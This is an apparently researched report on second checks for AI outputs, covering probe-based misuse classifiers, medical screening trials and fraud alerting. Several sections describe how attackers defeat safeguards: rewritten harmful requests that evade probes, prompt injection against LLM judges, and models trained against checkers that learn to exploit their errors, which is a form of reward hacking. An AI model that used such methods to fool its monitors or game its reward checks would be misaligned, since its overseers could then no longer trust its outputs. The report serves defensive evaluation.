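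With the probe in place, only the 5.5% of traffic it passed on took much computation to check, and total computation fell to about an eighth of the earlier version's. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that checked everything, partly because of newer models and other improvements. Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month from December 2025, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

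Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead only to a closer look. Fewer than one in 100 of the cases it passed on were flagged for refusal. Its misses matter more, because the expensive classifier never checks them.

Google's version uses two thresholds, as Kiyani and colleagues recommend. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) let a probe decide when its score was very low or very high and sent the cases in between to a language model. Their system checks users' requests rather than the model's answers. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone. Even a combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as the language model did better than the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more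 cases to the language model made the results worse. When setting the thresholds, Kramár, Engels and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare.

A probe still takes some time. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, held back every token until a probe had scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the model's four graphics processors, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe alone cut the loss to 0.6%, but it also meant 25% more hardware, so output per processor fell by about a fifth. Sharing is better unless the shorter wait is worth the price of the extra processor. The delay is comparable in *ADTGuard*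 (2026), a research prototype that adds about 12% to the total time and, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, raises the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds.

A costlier check is not always better. When both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions during calibration, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7%. The probe had the advantage of training on more than a million labelled passages about this kind of misuse. On short, isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms. In *HALLMARK*, language models cost about 100 times as much as rule-based tools for checking citations, and the most expensive one had only a middling false alarm rate. The extra cost was worthwhile mainly when many citations were wrong or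 a person reviewed the flagged ones.

It is harder to put a price on refusals than on computation, partly because an average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, so a biologist may see far more refusals than the average user. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to reduce false alarms, cutting the number of blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the blocks on potentially harmful work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where it presumably still considers a wrong acceptance much worse than a wrong rejection.

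## Does checking still work when inputs are hostile?

Checking still helps against an attacker, but usually much less than tests on ordinary cases suggest, because a catch rate is an average over the wrong answers in a test set, and attackers choose which cases to submit. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong answers. Someone who tries 22 versions of a bad request, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. If the checker always misses a certain kind of wrong answer, an attacker can exploit that repeatedly.

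A few such cases can matter as much as all the ordinary errors the checker misses. The hospital's checker with an 80% catch rate missed 100 errors in 10,000 cases, a residual error of 1.1%. If someone adds 100 cases that exploit a blind spot, accepted errors double and the residual error rises to 2.2%. The catch rate measured on ordinary cases would still be 80%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, observed a drop of this kind. They trained a probe, similar to the low-compute first checks at Anthropic and Google, to recognise harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the probe scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the harmful requests that an attack program had rewritten, because the rewriting moved their scores into the range of harmless ones.

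### Where the pressure comes from

An outsider can change the case itself, for instance by altering a photo of a skin lesion so that both the model and the checker misread it. They can also write text that the checker reads, for example by arguing for a stronger drug in a message added to a patient's file.

Retrying can also put pressure on the checker, even when no one intends harm. Suppose the model can't solve a problem and the checker accepts 10% of its wrong answers. If the system keeps requesting new answers until the checker accepts one, it will always return a wrong answer, after ten attempts on average. As with repeated checks, this selects for persuasive errors.

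Training a model against a checker has a stronger effect, because the model learns what the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, yet the model's score on a maths test rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. The model learned to produce that feature, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

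Nearly all the training experiments used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics, so the size of the effect could differ for medical advice. A model that deliberately targeted the checker's weak points would invalidate any estimate based on ordinary errors.

### How easily checkers accept wrong answers

Language models used as checkers tend to accept too many wrong answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. There are exceptions, such as a trained checker that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

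Robustness varies even more. When researchers submitted responses that contained no solution, the average false acceptance rate ranged from 6% for OpenAI's o1 to 81% for Llama-3-70B. Larger checkers were not reliably safer. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

Developers can retrain a checker on the weaknesses they find. In one experiment, retraining cut the average number of false acceptances during a training run from 655 to 42. But a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained checkers between 9% and 31% of the time. Retraining therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't ensure a reliable catch rate.

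Testers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, so their measurements may also be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many such judges performed close to random guessing for some combinations of attack and model, and that averaging several judges did not solve the problem. A hospital that tests its own defences should have people grade at least a sample of the results.

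### Keeping hostile text away from the checker

The simplest defence is to mark the untrusted text and warn the checker about it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels and warnings useful but notes that they don't create a hard boundary, because the model still reads instructions and untrusted text together.

Marking text as untrusted can even make attacks more successful. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, put the answer under review into a simulated tool result, a type of message that OpenAI tells its models to give no authority. They tested seven models on three judging tasks. Attacks became more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one, with no clear difference in the other 30. This may be because tools usually return true information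 during training, so models learn to trust them.

A plain warning sometimes worked much better. When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers, attacks succeeded 43% of the time without a warning and 2% with one. With both the warning and the simulated tool result, they succeeded 63% of the time. But across all models and tasks, warnings clearly helped in only 7 of 42 comparisons and made things worse in 3. Most of these changes had little effect on the scores of ordinary answers, so trying a warning is unlikely to disrupt normal grading.

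The program that reads the checker's verdict can also be a weak point. On one task, it used the first score in the checker's reply, and switching to the last score often greatly reduced the attacks' success rate.

A stronger defence limits what can leave the component that reads untrusted text. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), that component can return only restricted types of data, such as a number or a choice from a list, to the component that acts. An instruction hidden in a patient's letter therefore can't reach the component that places orders. The drawback is that the system can't do tasks that need the letter's full wording.

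Limiting a model to a fixed output format protects it more reliably against injected instructions than against persuasion. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns only a probability, an option or a score. Injected instructions steered 1.8% of its decisions. But outside comments that argued for a wrong answer without adding any facts reversed 34.7% of its correct decisions, and between 47% and 67% of those made by five other models.

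Wang and colleagues propose a defence called the Provenance Gate. The model decides once with all the text and once with only the record and entries from authorised sources. If the decisions differ, the gate returns the second one and holds the change. Unauthorised text therefore cannot change the gate's output, however persuasive it is. The gate blocked every attack they tried and needed at most one extra query.

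This protection causes delays when the outsider is right. If a patient writes that penicillin once caused a severe reaction, the gate will ignore the message until a nurse or doctor adds the allergy to the record, so a hospital would need to escalate held changes quickly. The gate offers no protection if an attacker can edit the record.

### Evidence that an attacker can't edit

A blood test is harder to influence than a message in a patient's file, so checking against independent data removes much of an outsider's control. It can also stop a model from drifting towards answers that merely look right. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a model trained on its own most common answers instead of known correct ones. Over long runs, this training collapsed. When the most common answer first had to be confirmed in Lean, one model averaged 35.4%, almost the same as the 35.6% it averaged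 when trained on the correct answers.

Independent checks don't have to cover everything. In another experiment, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random. Random checks can still show an adjudicator that its thresholds are out of date, but under this kind of pressure it may also need to concentrate on suspicious cases. Independent checks can reduce accuracy very little, but they take time and money, and many answers have nothing independent to check against.

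### Several safeguards against one attacker

Adding a different kind of safeguard should help if it is likely to block inputs that get past the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, including a filter for unusual text, a separate guard model and two probes. They used an attack program to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

The study first ran the attack twice with no safeguards. The results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62 because some requests were easier to get answered than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above or below that level. The study therefore couldn't show that any pair was independent, or that the safeguards' designs caused the overlap.

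The guard model provided most of the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different attacker, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. A hospital that used the 3% in its calculations would have underestimated the second attacker's success rate by a factor of six. Estimates calculated from each safeguard separately also underestimated how often attacks got through all seven together, wherever the data were precise enough to tell.

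False alarms also added up. Together, the safeguards refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% estimated from testing each one separately. Few hospitals would accept that refusal rate, even if the system stopped every attack.

A hospital could also use several models as checkers and look for disagreement. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), filters recognise injected instructions by their command words, but catching attacks that work through content requires comparing the verdicts of a committee of models. The paper's theoretical result on committee accuracy assumes that the members are independent. An attack that fools several models at once would break that assumption. Mixing model families did little to reduce false agreement even on the ordinary claims used by Gorbett and colleagues.

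### Routing rules that resist tampering

An attacker can also target the rule that decides who handles a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) reports that when small changes to images sent them to the weakest of three experts, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 13.4%. Sending too many cases to one expert can do damage too. In the earlier queueing example, adding one escalation every 11 hours could raise the average wait from five hours to about nine.

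One defence trains the routing rule on worst-case inputs. For each choice the rule can make, the training program searches for the small change to the image that most shifts the rule's scores, then penalises that shift. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to systems that learn to answer and to route at the same time.

The table compares standard and robust training. The last column gives the share of cases that would have to be attacks for robust training to be the better choice, assuming all errors are equally bad.

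| Images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under general attack | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), routing only | 72.8% → 67.0% | 17.2% → 49.8% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), answering and routing | 82.7% → 75.6% | 27.5% → 52.0% | 22% |
| Skin lesions, answering and routing | 83.4% → 81.8% | 30.8% → 71.1% | 4% |

When the attack aimed at the weak expert, robust training raised accuracy from 13.4% to 64.8%. The experts were simulations or other models, so the results don't show how real dermatologists would perform.

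Both papers prove only that lowering the training loss leads towards the best routing rule for a defined set of worst-case changes to the input, not that a particular trained system will reach a given accuracy. The changes must also stay below a fixed size, which makes sense for pixels but doesn't cover a persuasive letter.

### Managing the risk by system design

If attacks are rare, a robust model can make more errors overall than a standard one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) gives the example of a model that is 95% accurate on ordinary cases, when 1% of all cases are attacks. Even if every attack succeeds, the model is right in 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05% of cases. A robust model that is immune to attacks has to be at least that accurate to be worth using. The researchers estimate that it could also need 100 to 1,000 times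 as much computation to train.

Raff and colleagues therefore recommend making attacks harder or less rewarding first. A company can require users to register, add hand-written rules that are hard to get around, and retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also audit a random sample of decisions. If auditors who can recognise an attack find none in a sample of 300, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of all decisions.

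Some of the attacks above depended on access that a hospital doesn't have to give. Wang and colleagues' attack program could query the model up to 100 times per case and see its probabilities. Hiding the probabilities and limiting repeat queries would probably make such an attack harder, without making the model less accurate.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and found that ordinary security measures could have dealt with most of them. In one, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. Registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have defended the office better than improving the facial recognition. Attackers may also have easier options than fooling a model. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan could probably just change the diagnosis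 in the patient's record.

The argument depends heavily on how much more harm a successful attack does than an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much, the robust model in the example is worth using even at about 86% accuracy, ignoring the cost of training. Raff and colleagues accept that attacks can do far more harm than ordinary errors, since a borrower approved by mistake may repay the money while a criminal moves it abroad.

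They also name organisations that should make robust models a priority. Governments face other states with enormous resources, and banks face constant attacks because the rewards are high. Companies that supply models to other businesses can expose all their customers at once. A company that ships its model to users, as antivirus makers do, gives attackers a copy to study. Stolen training data or model details create a similar risk.

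The case for waiting is probably weaker for language models than for the image and malware classifiers in most of Raff and colleagues' examples. Altering pixels to fool a classifier takes technical skill, but anyone who can send a message to a hospital can try to persuade its checker. Raff and colleagues also expect the case to weaken over time, because the model will become the easiest thing to attack as companies secure everything else.

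## Does a second check make medical diagnosis safer?

A second check helps in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who worked with an AI model found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without one, and raised about as many false alarms. The evidence from primary care is weaker. An AI check on clinicians' decisions improved their notes, and reviewers judged that it reduced their errors, but a randomised trial did not show that it reduced treatment failures.

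In the hospital's arrangement, a simple component judges a more capable model, but most of this research tests other arrangements. In the primary care studies, a language model checks a human clinician. In the screening studies, people and a model read the same images, and people make the final decision. These studies show whether a second opinion catches errors. Only one study below, a simulation based on emergency department records, has a weaker model judge a stronger one.

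### Mammograms with two readers

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, but the radiologists still miss some cancers. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of these on the earlier mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

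The MASAI trial tested a different use of the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four Swedish sites randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a model scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The radiologists were the trusted party and made every decision. Because the model both selected cases for a second reader and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't show which helped more.

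Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

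An earlier analysis found that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. The trial therefore found more cancers with fewer human checks, probably in part because it assigned second readers mainly to the suspicious cases.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Follow-up over further screening rounds should help to tell these two groups apart.

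### When people overrule the model

In 2023 Google researchers published CoDoC, an early system that learned from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic model's score and when to defer to a clinician. Google's later work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) replaced one of the two human readers with a model and left difficult cases to *arbitration*, in which senior readers make the final decision.

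On old mammograms from 125,000 women, the model found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.54, according to Imperial College London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing one of two human readers with the model would cut ordinary readings by people by 46% but increase arbitration readings by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The study's totals imply that one arbitration reading takes as much time as five ordinary ones, so the overall saving in readers' time would be 32%. The human and AI pair found more cancers overall than two people did, but missed 40 that the two people had found, including 35 that were high-risk.

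A model's extra detections are useful only if the arbitrators accept them. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a group of 50,000 women whose later health was already known. They rejected many of the model's false alarms, but also some correct detections of cancers that doctors had originally diagnosed between screenings or at the next round. Although the arbitrators were experts, they rejected these detections because they could not see what the model had detected, and a mark on an image does not prove that cancer is present. After arbitration, one reader and the model were about as accurate as two readers.

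The GEMINI study used the model to check human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the model sent 1,345 cases (12.4%) for an extra human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer. Most reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds, so each extra cancer took roughly two hours of reading to find. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. Whether the other 449 reviews are worth doing to find one more cancer depends on how many senior readers a clinic has.

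All of these British results except GEMINI's come from simulations on old cases, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that such simulations may underestimate how much arbitration a live system needs. A much larger live test began in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that the £10 million trial is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

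### A model that checks clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit. The officer then sees a green tick, a yellow bell that they can ignore, or a red pop-up that they have to acknowledge. The model checks the officer's work, but Penda doesn't trust the model enough to let it block a decision, so the officer is also the adjudicator and decides whether to accept the model's criticism of their own work.

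The check can matter a great deal in a single case. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri credits the tool for the finding and described it to Michigan Public (2026) as "something I would have missed on any other day".

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave half of its clinicians the tool, effectively at random. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared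 with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

A later study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm, for instance from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but plausible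 values range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial suggests that a very large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The trial was planned around a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool may still be worth its price, since the model cost 4 cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, though these figures exclude the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

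### Missing ground truth

The physicians who rated Penda's visits saw only the clinicians' notes. If a clinician never asked about a symptom, the notes may look consistent but still lead to the wrong diagnosis.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem by having a doctor examine every patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers wrote care plans, then revised them after a language model checked and commented on their work. An on-site doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both versions of each plan without being told which was which.

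After reading the comments, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they reported that the model helped them provide better care. But the on-site doctors saw almost no difference. They found a missing diagnosis in about 43% of plans both before and after the comments. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

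Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 of these patients judged that the comments reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined the same patients put the reduction at only 4 points, which could be chance. The on-site doctors could be wrong, though. Much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic doctors may have better understood the long-term risks.

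Laboratory tests provided a more objective measure for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia. After the comments, health workers ordered fewer unneeded malaria tests but more unneeded tests for the other two conditions. They did not detect more of the actual cases of any of the three.

This is a reason to discount the 2025 Penda study, whose raters also worked from notes. The apparent benefit was even larger when Korom and colleagues had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. A hospital that used one language model to check its clinicians and another to measure the improvement would probably overestimate the improvement. Screening is easier to evaluate because a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually.

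### Ignored alarms and bad advice

Clinicians can ignore a good alert or follow a bad one, and Penda's did both.

In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 92% of them to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28% of cases.

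Penda had already worked hard to make the alerts tolerable. In early tests, red pop-ups appeared so often for gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold. Closing one pop-up could also trigger another before the clinician had finished typing, which engineers had to fix. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians who saw the alerts left serious problems unresolved almost as often as those who never saw them. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how they ranked against the others, and the number of unresolved alerts fell substantially. The share of visits that triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, perhaps because clinicians had learned what the tool looked for. The randomised trial added no such incentives, which may be one reason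 it found less benefit.

The opposite problem appeared in an earlier version of the tool, which clinicians consulted on request. Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. The physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 of them, and clinicians let it into the final notes in 67 of those cases, more than half. In 118 cases the tool led the clinician to remove a risk completely, so by this count it did more good than harm, if the harms were about equally serious.

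Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the same version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, as in the larger review, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counts as unsafe, or the tool had changed between the reviews. Either way, a small internal audit is weak evidence that a checker is safe.

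The health workers in Kano were no better at filtering advice. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the on-site doctor's choice as towards it. The workers followed about a third of them and did only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. They reported a model error in 0.5% of visits, although more than half said afterwards that the model sometimes made errors. Workers had to write an explanation to report an error, so a hospital that relies on such reports to monitor its checker may learn of very few of the checker's mistakes.

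Over-reliance on AI is also a problem outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of experiments in many fields, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The readers in GEMINI, however, dismissed more than half of the model's extra alerts after looking at each woman's previous mammograms, which the model had not used. People may be much better at rejecting bad advice when they have evidence that the model lacks.

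That would also help where a doctor has to sign off an AI consultation. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google researchers had a model interview actors who played patients. The model, as the untrusted party, could propose a diagnosis and a plan but could not give the patient medical advice until a primary care physician had reviewed them. In 60 scenarios, its proposals led to better final decisions than proposals from clinicians working under the same restriction. A study using actors with scripted illnesses can't measure how many wrong plans a doctor would approve at the end of a long shift, and the results from Nairobi and Kano suggest the number could be high.

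### A simple model that audits a stronger one

An *auditor model* predicts when another model is likely to be wrong, so that the system can hide that prediction and leave the clinician to decide alone. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on emergency department records from Nashville and Boston. The untrusted model combined up to 1,000 decision trees. At triage it predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care within a day, and at discharge it predicted whether the patient would return within 30 days. The auditors were much simpler, either a weighted sum of a few inputs or a set of small decision trees.

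The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but their reactions to the model were simulated. The simulated clinicians always accepted predictions for certain patients, such as the elderly, and accepted 20% of predictions for other patients. They changed their minds only when the model predicted something worse than they had expected.

The table shows how often each arrangement predicted a higher risk for a patient who had the bad outcome than for one who didn't. Random guessing would score 50%. The last column covers three versions of the auditor.

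| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians see every prediction | Auditor hides some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 77.2% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 77.3–78.4% |
| Triage, Boston | 80.4% | 88.1% | 83.7% | 80.6–81.1% |
| Discharge, Nashville | 90.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 90.5–91.4% |
| Discharge, Boston | 92.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 88.5–91.7% |
| Triage, Nashville, near-perfect model | 77.2% | 94.8% | 94.1% | 77.2–84.2% |

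The auditors were useful at discharge, where the model was worse than the clinicians and would have misled them. But switching the model off would have provided nearly all of that benefit, and more in Boston. At triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, the auditors hid many good predictions. With the near-perfect model, clinicians using one of the auditors did no better than they would have alone.

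These results give reason to doubt that a simple checker can supervise a much better model, but they are far from decisive. The near-perfect model was artificial. It looked up the right answer and gave it 95% of the time, so its errors were random and had no pattern for an auditor to learn. The auditors also learned from the main model's training cases, where a model usually makes fewer mistakes than on new patients. A test with real clinicians could give better or worse results.

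Hiding predictions could also make people trust the remaining ones too much. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians may learn that any prediction they can see has passed an audit. If the patient population then changes and nobody updates the auditor, the wrong predictions it misses will reach clinicians with its implied approval.

An auditor might also learn that the model does badly for one group of patients and hide most of its predictions for them, so that only other patients benefit. Brown and colleagues looked for this by comparing error rates by race, age and sex. They found that auditing was at least as fair as the clinicians alone when the model was better than the clinicians, but that the clinicians alone were as fair or fairer when they were better than the model. Live trials provide little evidence on fairness. The Penda trial found no sign that the tool's effect varied with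 patients' age or sex, but with fewer than 200 treatment failures it could have missed a real difference. MASAI did not collect data on ethnicity, so it can't show whether the model worked equally well for women of different ethnicities.

### Screening and emergency care

Women who come for screening usually have no symptoms, so a programme can take days to settle a disagreement. The main difficulty in screening is that cancer is rare. In MASAI's AI group, screening found cancer in about 6 in 1,000 women and gave about 15 in 1,000 a false alarm. A second reader with a slightly higher false alarm rate would send hundreds more healthy women for tests, so it makes sense to use the available time for arbitration and comparison with older images.

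Clinicians have much less time. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore moved the check earlier and preferred a fast model to slower reasoning models. When heavy use slowed the system, alerts again arrived too late, and engineers had to cut the average response time to under three seconds.

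An emergency department can't delay treatment to wait for a verdict. Staff can treat the most dangerous plausible condition first while the check runs, as in the earlier example of the patient with sepsis. An auditor suits this setting in one respect, because when it hides a prediction, the clinician can act on their own judgement immediately. The department could also let the check raise a patient's priority but not lower it, which is how the simulated clinicians used the model. A false alarm then takes up staff time and makes other patients wait longer, but no patient's priority is lowered because a model wrongly classified them as safe.

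None of these studies tested a check on live emergencies, and the Penda trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation. A hospital could start with what Penda calls shadow mode, in which the model reviews real cases and records its alerts without showing them to anyone. Before any clinician has to act on an alert, staff could compare the recorded alerts with what happened to the patients.

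## Can fraud detection use a second check, and which sectors need one most?

Fraud detection can use a second check, mainly to clear false alarms. Fraud is even rarer among payments than cancer is among women screened for it, so most payments a model flags are honest. Aircraft control, reactor shutdown and urgent diagnosis need a second check most, because their worst errors kill people. Simple checks work well for aircraft and reactors, but much less well for diagnosis.

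### When most alerts are false

Suppose a bank's model screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. That produces 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the 10,890 alerts are correct. Most alerts are false even at a 1% false alarm rate because there are 999 honest payments for every fraud.

Suppose a second check reviews the alerts, keeping 95% of the correct ones and clearing 80% of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so 30% of the remaining alerts are correct. If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, the work falls from 908 hours to 238. But the number of missed frauds rises from 100 to 145, because the check wrongly clears 45 frauds and can't catch any that didn't trigger an alert.

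The bank could instead run two models on every payment and block any payment that either model flags. If both models have the original error rates and make mistakes independently, they miss only 10 frauds, but they also block 19,880 honest payments. Fewer than 5% of the blocked payments are fraudulent.

The better choice depends on how much worse a missed fraud is than a blocked honest payment. Clearing alerts spares 7,992 honest customers but lets 45 more frauds through, or about 178 customers spared for each additional missed fraud. Blocking a payment when either model flags it stops 90 more frauds but affects 9,890 more honest customers, or about 110 for each additional fraud stopped.

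*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, which handled 5.94 billion transfers a month in 2025. The average transfer was 414 reais (R$414), and the average fraud among the complaints that banks accepted was R$1,975. The researchers assume that blocking an honest payment does R$50 of harm plus 2% of the amount, or about R$58 for an average transfer. An average missed fraud then does as much harm as about 34 blocked honest payments. At that ratio, clearing alerts is well worth the extra missed frauds.

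The result also depends on how common fraud is. Of every million Pix payments, customers contested about 300, and banks accepted 56 of those complaints. The table applies the error rates above to both figures and to the original example. It shows the money saved minus the harm to honest customers, in thousands of reais per million payments, assuming banks would otherwise recover nothing.

| Frauds per million payments | Block every alert from one model | Block only alerts that survive a second check | Block if either of two models objects |
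|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | −483 | −22 | −1,050 |
| 300 | −49 | +390 | −573 |
| 1,000 | +1,195 | +1,572 | +797 |

The second check gives the best result in every row. At 300 frauds per million, it turns a small loss into a clear gain. At 56 per million, blocking does slightly more harm than good even after the second check, so the bank would need a more accurate model or a milder response than blocking. The true rate of fraud is uncertain, because some victims never complain and some complaints don't concern fraud.

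The harm to honest customers is also uncertain. If it were below about R$15 per payment, blocking payments that either model flags would give the best result at 1,000 frauds per million. A short delay might well do less harm than that, which is one reason to hold suspicious payments before refusing them.

### Before, during and after payment

Pix payments settle in seconds, and the bank that sent one can't reverse it. Brazil's rules give banks several opportunities to intervene.

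| Stage | Time limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check before payment | Seconds | No time for a person to look |
| Hold by the sending bank | 30 minutes by day, 60 at night | The payment goes through if nobody decides in time |
| Precautionary block by the receiving bank | 72 hours | The bank has to suspect the payment before the money moves on |
| Complaint after payment | The customer has 80 days to complain | The money has often gone |

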